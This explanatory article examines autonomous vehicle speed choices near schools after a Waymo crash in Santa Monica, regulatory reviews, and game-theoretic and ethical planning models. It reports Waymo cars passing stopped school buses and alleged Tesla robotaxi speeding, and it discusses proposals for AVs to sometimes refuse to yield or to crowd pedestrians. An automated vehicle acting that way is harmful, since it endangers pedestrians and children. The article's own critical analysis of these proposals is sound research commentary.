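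Some evidence about human drivers supports the same conclusion. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, says in the same article that Waymo should release its video to show what the child was doing before she emerged.

Some human drivers are less careful than the one Koopman describes. Billy Riggs, who studies AVs at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The taxi may well have been slow compared with other drivers on that street, but a car can be safer than the average driver and still be going too fast for the conditions.

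In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. The company describes it as a benchmark for how well a careful, competent human driver avoids collisions. ReD would resolve Koopman's objection only if the simulated driver also chose its approach speed before any danger was visible.

The car was traveling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. It had just turned a corner and may still have been speeding up, so the low speed doesn't show that the software was limiting its speed as a precaution.

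The crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the taxi was therefore probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible, but the distances don't establish it. On the assumptions above, the taxi was about 23 feet past the end of the zone when the girl appeared. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by then with gentle acceleration of about 0.9 metres per second squared.

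The NTSB's preliminary report makes no finding about reckless behaviour or whether the speed was appropriate, although Newton also reports that the agency found no reckless behaviour. According to the preliminary report, which names no probable cause, all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and what the car did after the impact. It is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools and whether they keep to posted limits there.

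### Obeying the limit, matching traffic or going slower

The simplest policy is to obey the posted limit, which is easy to program and which a regulator can check from the car's records. Judging by Campolettano and colleagues' estimate for full compliance, it would also be a large improvement on how people drive now. On a single-lane street, a car that keeps to the limit also slows the drivers behind it.

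But a speed limit is fixed for a stretch of street at all hours, so it doesn't change when there is a line of stopped cars. In Santa Monica the limit rose from 15 to 25 mph within sight of the school, but the danger continued past the sign. The software must also know the limit. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to its earlier report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised driving system often misread limits.

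Tesla's supporters instead favour matching the speed of surrounding traffic. Avoiding dangerous overtaking is a good reason to do this on a fast two-lane road, but a weak one on a street with parked cars and pedestrians. If a person appears 10 metres ahead of a car that takes 0.5 seconds to start braking, driving at 30 mph instead of 25 raises the impact speed from 18 to 26 mph (29 to 42 km/h) and roughly triples the person's chance of dying.

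Going with the flow also copies other people's speeding, and it gives the drivers behind the AVs no reason to slow down.

A third policy is to obey the limit in general but drive below it near schools, parked cars and queues of traffic. The calculations for hidden pedestrians support this policy, because it slows the car where a few miles per hour matter most. Slowing early could also reduce rear-end crashes, because gentle braking gives the driver behind more warning than an emergency stop.

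Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017), in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, warn that an overly conservative driving strategy wastes time and leads to congestion and road rage. They used 2,973 encounters between university buses and pedestrians in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to simulate how people walk in front of an approaching vehicle. They propose judging an AV on both its crash rate and the time it takes to get through the crossing, each compared with a human driver's. An emergency-braking test alone would not penalize an AV for driving too slowly.

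A lower speed also protects people when the software fails. *The Case for Lower Speed Autonomous Vehicle On-Road Testing* made this point in 2018, when most AVs still had a human ready to take over. It recommends testing below 25 mph first and raising the speed once a system has proved itself. At low speed, less depends on last-second braking working properly. If an AV doesn't notice a person at all, it hits them at its full travel speed. The article does not argue that finished AVs should always be slow.

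The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating around its schools when children are arriving or leaving, after the company's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). After the Santa Monica crash, the Teamsters union called on California to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely, according to Newton's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026).

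Keeping AVs away from schools would prevent collisions like the one in Santa Monica, but it would not remove the traffic. The taxi in that collision had just brought someone to the school, who might otherwise have come in a car with a human driver. Whether children would be safer depends on how fast human drivers go and how closely they watch the road. An AV that passes schools at 12 mph would probably be safer than either a typical driver or an AV at 17 mph. The case for a ban is stronger if a company's cars keep breaking the rules that protect children, as the Austin district says Waymo's did.

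### Tesla's school-zone petition and speed profiles

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) opened a review on 9 October, covering about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's notice lists no crashes or injuries.

The purpose of the review is to decide whether to grant the petition and open a full investigation, so it is not a finding that the cars were speeding. Claims Journal reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three videos are too few to show how often cars in a fleet of 1,000 speed, but Tesla's speed records could show this.

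In a school zone, driving even slightly over the speed limit matters. At the distances in the Santa Monica crash, an AV that kept to a 15 mph limit would stop in time, while one travelling at 20 mph would hit the child at 13 mph.

The speed profiles in Tesla's supervised driver assistance range from a slow one called "Sloth" to a fast one called "Mad Max". A setting like "Mad Max" would be hard to justify in a driverless taxi, because the passenger would save a few seconds while people outside the car would bear most of the added risk.

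### What the rules require

Rules for vehicles mostly test how well a car brakes once a person is visible. The American standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, applies to new cars and light trucks from September 2029 under its original timetable. A car must avoid touching a test dummy in several situations:

| Test in daylight | Highest test speed |
|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind parked vehicles | 50 km/h |
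| Adult crosses in plain view | 60 km/h |
| Adult walks along the road ahead | 65 km/h |

A car that passes the first of these tests can still be unsafe at 50 km/h beside parked cars. Even if it brakes at 9 metres per second squared after 0.2 seconds, it needs 13.5 metres to stop from that speed. If a child appeared 10 metres ahead, the car would hit the child at about 29 km/h. The test shows that the brakes work when there is enough room, so the driver or planner still has to leave that room.

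The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h and required the car to avoid hitting a person in plain view who was crossing at up to 5 km/h. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The crossing requirement does not cover people hidden from view.

The European Union's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles more broadly requires the software to handle the critical situations that its maker can reasonably foresee in the conditions it is designed for. A child running out near a school is clearly foreseeable, but this general duty does not specify a speed.

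Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to Koopman's standard. It requires the government to write safety principles under which AVs will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Highway Code already advises drivers to go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, which is the same rule as the speed-cap formula.

Similarly, California's basic speed law forbids people from driving faster than is reasonable for the traffic and visibility, even below the posted limit. By that standard, the taxi in Santa Monica could have been going too fast even though it was 8 mph under the limit.

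## Deciding when to give way and how to weigh a collision

An AV that drives slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out is safer, but people then have less reason to wait for it. If enough of them step out in front of it, the AV may hardly move. Its maker therefore has to decide whether it should always give way. The maker also has to decide how the software should compare plans that expose people to different risks.

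### Always giving way

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes crossing the road as a game of Chicken. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even where they have the right of way, because they have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV removes that doubt about the driver. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model waits for a conventional car but crosses in front of a self-driving one.

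In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares riding in an AV to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", and expects some people in dense city centres to walk or cycle rather than ride. Cities could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and penalising jaywalkers. They could also turn more streets over to pedestrians and have AVs drop people off at the edge of the district.

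The argument depends on Millard-Ball's condition that people can cross safely at will only if the AV has enough room to brake, given its speed and the sight lines.

The delay depends on how often people cross. Suppose an AV travelling at 30 km/h brakes to a stop at 2.5 metres per second squared, waits 2.7 seconds for someone to cross, and accelerates back to 30 km/h at the same rate. The stop delays the AV by about 6 seconds. Ten such stops in a kilometre would cut its average speed to 20 km/h. It would come to a standstill only if people crossed in an almost continuous stream, as they might outside a station at rush hour.

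### Whether people take advantage

In *Wait or cross?*, an Australian survey of 493 people by Zhao's team, respondents said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars. In a Chinese survey of 589 people by Feng's team, those who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross. Both surveys measured intentions, and people may be more careful when a real car is coming.

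*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a 2019 video analysis as evidence that pedestrians may exploit an AV's caution once they understand it. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) warns that some people might block empty AVs on purpose, as people have done to robots in shopping malls. The interviews about driverless shuttles in Norway found that cyclists in Oslo became bolder but pedestrians in Kongsberg did not.

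No one seems to have published a count of how often people step out in front of robotaxis compared with human-driven cars. Waymo's driving logs could settle the question, since they would show whether its cars stop for pedestrians more often over time on the same streets.

Such a count would have to separate exploitation from ordinary use of the right of way. Many human drivers fail to yield at marked crosswalks. If more people cross there because AVs do yield, the AVs lose time, but the law is working as intended.

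### Fines and priority for vehicles

Michieli and Badia suggest giving vehicles priority and fining people who cross anyway. These are their payoffs for a cyclist and an AV under the new rules, with the cyclist's first:

| | AV goes | AV stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist yields | 18, 10 | 15, 4 |
| Cyclist walks | −500, −400 | 0, 5 |
| Cyclist cycles | −600, −200 | 5, 5 |

Whatever the AV does, the cyclist does best by yielding. When the cyclist yields, the AV's payoff is 10 for going and 4 for stopping, so it goes. Yield/go is therefore the only equilibrium, and it produces no collisions.

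The fine takes 15 points off the cyclist's payoff for riding past a stopped AV, reducing it from 20 to 5. Michieli and Badia also raise the cyclist's payoff when both sides wait from 3 to 15, because the rules now require the cyclist to wait. Without that increase, riding across would still be the better choice. Real cyclists may care less about the rules, as Bjørnskau found at Norwegian zebra crossings.

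Michieli and Badia also assume that everyone who crosses illegally pays the fine. With their new payoffs, the authorities would have to catch more than a third of offenders to make waiting the better choice when the AV stops, and even then the fine would not deter small children.

One important advantage of the proposal is that it can work without any threat of a collision. Suppose the AV has legal priority but still brakes for anyone who rides out. The cyclist then gets 5 for riding and 18 for letting the AV pass, so yielding is still better.

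An AV that relied on its priority and didn't prepare to brake would be much more dangerous. With the payoffs in the table, going is better than stopping only if fewer than about 2.8% of cyclists ride out.

### Sequential Chicken

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) propose that an AV should sometimes refuse to yield. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles. Their paths are divided into squares, and on each turn they simultaneously choose their speeds, either slow (one square) or fast (two squares). Going slow delays them, but a crash is much worse for both. A crash happens if both are at the crossing point or one square from it on the same turn.

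Let v(y, x) be the expected payoffs for the two sides when the vehicle is y squares away and the pedestrian is x squares away. This is the equilibrium value of a small game whose outcomes are the possible positions on the next turn:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Vehicle fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The full version also keeps track of the turn number. A computer solves the game backwards, starting from the positions where someone has passed or both have crashed.

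Suppose both are three squares away. If both go fast, they crash. If both slow down, each is then two squares away, and every choice on the next turn leads to a crash. They avoid a crash only if exactly one of them slows down. If a crash is far worse than a delay, each slows down with a probability of about one half, and they crash about half the time.

Working backwards in the same way gives a crash probability of one in three from four squares away, one in five from five squares and one in 55 from ten. These figures apply when the vehicle and the pedestrian are exactly tied and a delay matters little to either. Crashes are more likely when a delay matters more. Once one slows and the other does not, the tie is over and the faster one goes first.

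The vehicle makes progress because pedestrians know it might not yield. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal of intent, the best strategies must include some chance of a collision.

### A trial at walking pace

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model with a real AV that carries one person. They limited its speed to 0.2 metres per second (0.7 km/h). Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times, placing one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. A passenger could stop the vehicle by releasing a switch, and the crossing then counted as a failure.

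Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were contests in which the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided at their current speeds. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these. That figure is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer each time the pedestrian went first and farther away each time the vehicle did, which would tend to even out the results.

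People became more likely to yield as they got closer to the crossing point, much as the model predicts. In the last metre, though, they nearly always yielded, while the model predicts they would about half the time. The model fitted best when a crash counted as only as bad as a three-second delay, whereas the vehicle's software counted it as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

Treating a collision as equal to three seconds of lost time may be reasonable for a bump with something that moves at 0.7 km/h, but not for being hit by a car. At 30 km/h, the same vehicle would have about 1,700 times as much kinetic energy. It would also need several metres to stop, so the passenger could not save someone by stopping it at the last moment. The passenger made three emergency stops in the trial, and the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would otherwise have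 been less aggressive.

In earlier experiments, the amount of time people would give up to avoid a crash depended heavily on the setting. Camara and Fox report that when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, avoiding a crash also seemed to be worth about three seconds to them. In virtual reality, where a car could appear to hit them, people behaved as though avoiding a crash was worth almost unlimited time.

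The trial also had no comparison vehicle that always gave way, so it doesn't show that a vehicle gets through faster by sometimes refusing to yield.

### Objections to threatening pedestrians

A company that programs its cars to occasionally hit someone is planning to injure people. Camara and Fox accept that this would be unethical. They also say a court might regard a resulting death as premeditated, and therefore as murder rather than manslaughter.

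Camara and Fox suggest replacing rare collisions with milder penalties that happen more often. An AV could sound its horn, spray water at someone who keeps blocking it, or drive close enough to make that person uncomfortable. They favour driving close, and cite research in which people's personal space extends to about 1.2 metres. They add that it is unclear whether inflicting even small penalties on the public is legal.

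Driving into someone's personal space is reasonably safe only at low speed. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, an AV can stop within 1.2 metres only if it is travelling at 11 km/h or less. A delivery robot on a shared path could come that close, but a car at 30 km/h could not without risking the collision that the milder penalty was meant to replace. The method also assumes that the person notices the vehicle, but someone who is blind or looking at a phone may not.

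### What the planner should minimise

Even an AV that always tries to give way has to choose between paths and speeds that carry some risk. Let pᵢ(u) be the chance that plan u causes a collision that injures person i, and Hᵢ(u) the harm that the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimise collisions | choose the plan with the lowest Σ pᵢ(u) |
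| Minimise severity-weighted risk | choose the plan with the lowest Σ pᵢ(u)Hᵢ(u) |
| Cap individual risk | allow only plans with pᵢ(u)Hᵢ(u) ≤ R_max for every person |

Suppose a planner can take a car through a crossing at 30 or 45 km/h, and predicts that fewer people will step out in front of it at the higher speed. The collision counts below are invented. The other columns use Monfort and Mueller's results for lethality (0.9% at 30 km/h and 5.6% at 45 km/h) and for the chance of at least a serious injury from the median car (about 13% and 32%).

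| Per million encounters | Collisions | Serious injuries or deaths | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow plan, 30 km/h | 30 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Fast plan, 45 km/h | 20 | 6.4 | 1.1 |

A planner that minimises collisions chooses the fast plan, and one that minimises severity-weighted risk chooses the slow plan.

The definition of harm can also change which plan ranks better. If the fast plan caused only 10 collisions, it would lead to 3.2 serious injuries or deaths, including 0.56 deaths. It would then be better than the slow plan on serious injuries and deaths combined, but worse on deaths alone.

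Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the chance of a serious injury as their measure of harm. They deliberately don't judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Their formulas for a collision between A and B are

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

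Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel, and Δv is how much the collision changes a road user's speed. The constants were estimated from American crash data. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 95% of the impact speed and the car's by 5%, so nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian.

The planner's harm estimates leave out personal characteristics such as age, in line with ethics guidelines. This stops the planner from giving one person's life more weight than another's, but it also makes the planner underestimate how badly a given impact would hurt an older person.

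A planner can also weigh severity once a collision is unavoidable. Pickering and Burnham simulate a car travelling at 72 km/h that must hit either two pedestrians or a barrier 10 metres ahead. Their software steers towards the less severe outcome, but braking here only slows the car to 62 km/h. With the same brakes, a car travelling at just under 36 km/h would have stopped before reaching either.

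### Capping the risk to one person

Minimising total risk can leave one person with most of it. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of an AV driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck protects the AV's passengers but puts the cyclist in more danger. Carmakers may be tempted to favour their passengers, because research suggests people approve of AVs that minimise overall risk but would prefer one that protects them.

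Suppose one position gives the cyclist a risk of 6 units and the passenger none, while another gives each of them 4. The first position has the lower total, but a cap of 5 units per person would rule it out.

Geisslinger and colleagues propose a cap, R_max, on the risk that a plan may impose on any one person. The planner excludes every plan that exceeds the cap, then weighs risk, travel time and comfort to choose among the rest. If no plan meets both the cap and the software's other requirements, the planner chooses by risk alone until one does. In their example, an AV stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the cap.

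*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* does not give a value for R_max, which cannot be zero because the AV would never move. The paper suggests today's human drivers as a starting point, though it predicts the public will demand a much higher standard from AVs. It proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

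A cap on the risk of each manoeuvre can still leave a high total risk for people who meet the cars often. A limit of one death per million encounters would rule out the fast plan in the worked example, but someone who met ten cars a day, each at that limit, would have about a 1 in 270 chance of being killed each year. A useful limit would have to be far lower, or account for how often the same people meet the company's cars.

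### Fairness and responsibility

Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles to compare the risks of the plans that remain:

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B is the average risk per person, J_E measures how unequally the plan divides the risk, and J_M depends on the worst possible harm to anyone, however unlikely. The weights w set how much each principle counts. J_R reduces the weight of risks to people responsible for creating them, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

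J_R is partly intended to discourage people from exploiting cautious AVs. The AV would give somewhat less weight to the safety of someone who deliberately runs out in front of it. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

The AV is meant never to gain by increasing the risk to a responsible person, but the published formulas don't guarantee this. They divide J_B, but not J_R, by the number of people. With four people present, increasing the risk to anyone with a responsibility score above a quarter would lower the total cost. Dividing J_R by the same number would fix this, and may be what was intended.

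They compared their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a selfish one, which considered only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The 100 highest risks for each group of road users were much lower for pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles with their planner than with the selfish one, and similar for the AV itself.

The simulated accidents gave weaker support. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, possibly because there were few accidents. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation didn't react to the AV, so the results don't show whether that principle would discourage people from stepping into the road.

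*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that an AV must also consider the risk from each road user's perspective. For instance, a planner might calculate that passing close to a cyclist is safe, while the cyclist feels in danger because they don't know what the AV will do next.

### Preparing for someone who crosses anyway

A yield/go decision works only if pedestrians and cyclists do what the AV expects. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) studies players who prepare for others to deviate somewhat from their expected behaviour. In one example, a parent and daughter can wait or cross as an AV approaches, and the AV can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop.

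In one of the ordinary equilibria, the AV maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses instead, the AV's payoff is −50 and the family's is −100.

In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, assuming that the other's behaviour may differ from the equilibrium by up to ε:

best strategy = the p that maximises min U(p, σ), over all σ within ε of the other player's equilibrium strategy

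U is the player's expected payoff and σ is what the other player might do. In this example, if the family's equilibrium strategy is to wait, an ε of 0.05 means the AV allows for a 5% chance that they cross.

When ε reaches 0.03, the AV decelerates instead of maintaining its speed, while the family still waits. Between 0.11 and 0.65, this is the only equilibrium. At 0.66 and above, the AV stops and the family waits, so neither moves. Lanzetti and colleagues also find that once 3% of families cross unexpectedly, decelerating gives the AV a better average payoff than maintaining its speed.

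Those thresholds come from invented payoffs, and someone still has to choose ε. But the general result supports slowing down before anyone has stepped out, even where people usually wait, because the AV loses a little time but can avoid the worst outcome.

Slowing down may also encourage more people to cross, because it looks like yielding. If the AV slows and then stops for anyone who steps out, people can learn to exploit it, as they could an AV that always gives way. Fines for stepping out or a clear signal that the AV isn't yielding might help, but the AV would still have to be ready to stop.

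### Driving faster to deter people from crossing

A company could discourage people from stepping out in front of its AVs by raising the cars' speed, without programming them not to yield. In Millard-Ball's argument, pedestrians take over the street only because AVs have room to stop. At higher speeds, pedestrians could no longer count on that.

Passengers would arrive sooner, and the AV would stop for fewer people if the deterrent worked. A company could also deter people without meaning to. In the worked example, a planner that minimises predicted collisions would choose the fast plan because it predicts that fewer people will cross.

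People outside the car would bear most of the risk, especially those who aren't deterred because they don't see the car or misjudge it. Suppose driving at 45 km/h instead of 30 km/h prevented every collision with someone who was paying attention. Deaths would still rise if inattentive people accounted for more than 16% of the collisions at 30 km/h, using Monfort and Mueller's lethality curve. The threshold is 25% with Hussain and colleagues' pooled curve and 44% with Tefft's. All three would be lower if the calculation included the faster car's longer stopping distance.

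The effect on attentive people is uncertain too. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that pedestrians can estimate a vehicle's speed correctly when it is below 45 km/h. If pedestrians are less accurate above that speed, a further increase in speed may deter few additional people while making collisions much deadlier.

In Tian and colleagues' model, people are less likely to cross in front of a faster car when its distance is held fixed, but more likely to cross when the time gap is held fixed. A company that tested its cars only at fixed distances could therefore conclude that speed deters people from crossing, then find that more of them accept short time gaps at higher speeds on an open street.

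Game theory doesn't clearly support deterrence either. According to Soni and Fox, making the vehicle stronger than the pedestrian in Sequential Chicken makes the vehicle less likely to yield and doesn't change the pedestrian's chance of yielding. That would cause more collisions. In an earlier review, however, Camara and Fox say that the weaker side yields more often.

A company could avoid rewarding its planner for frightening pedestrians by having it assume that the same number of people will step out at either speed. In the worked example, the fast plan would then have at least 30 collisions per million encounters instead of 20, because a faster car needs more room to stop. It would no longer have fewer collisions than the slow plan, and it would cause more serious injuries and deaths.
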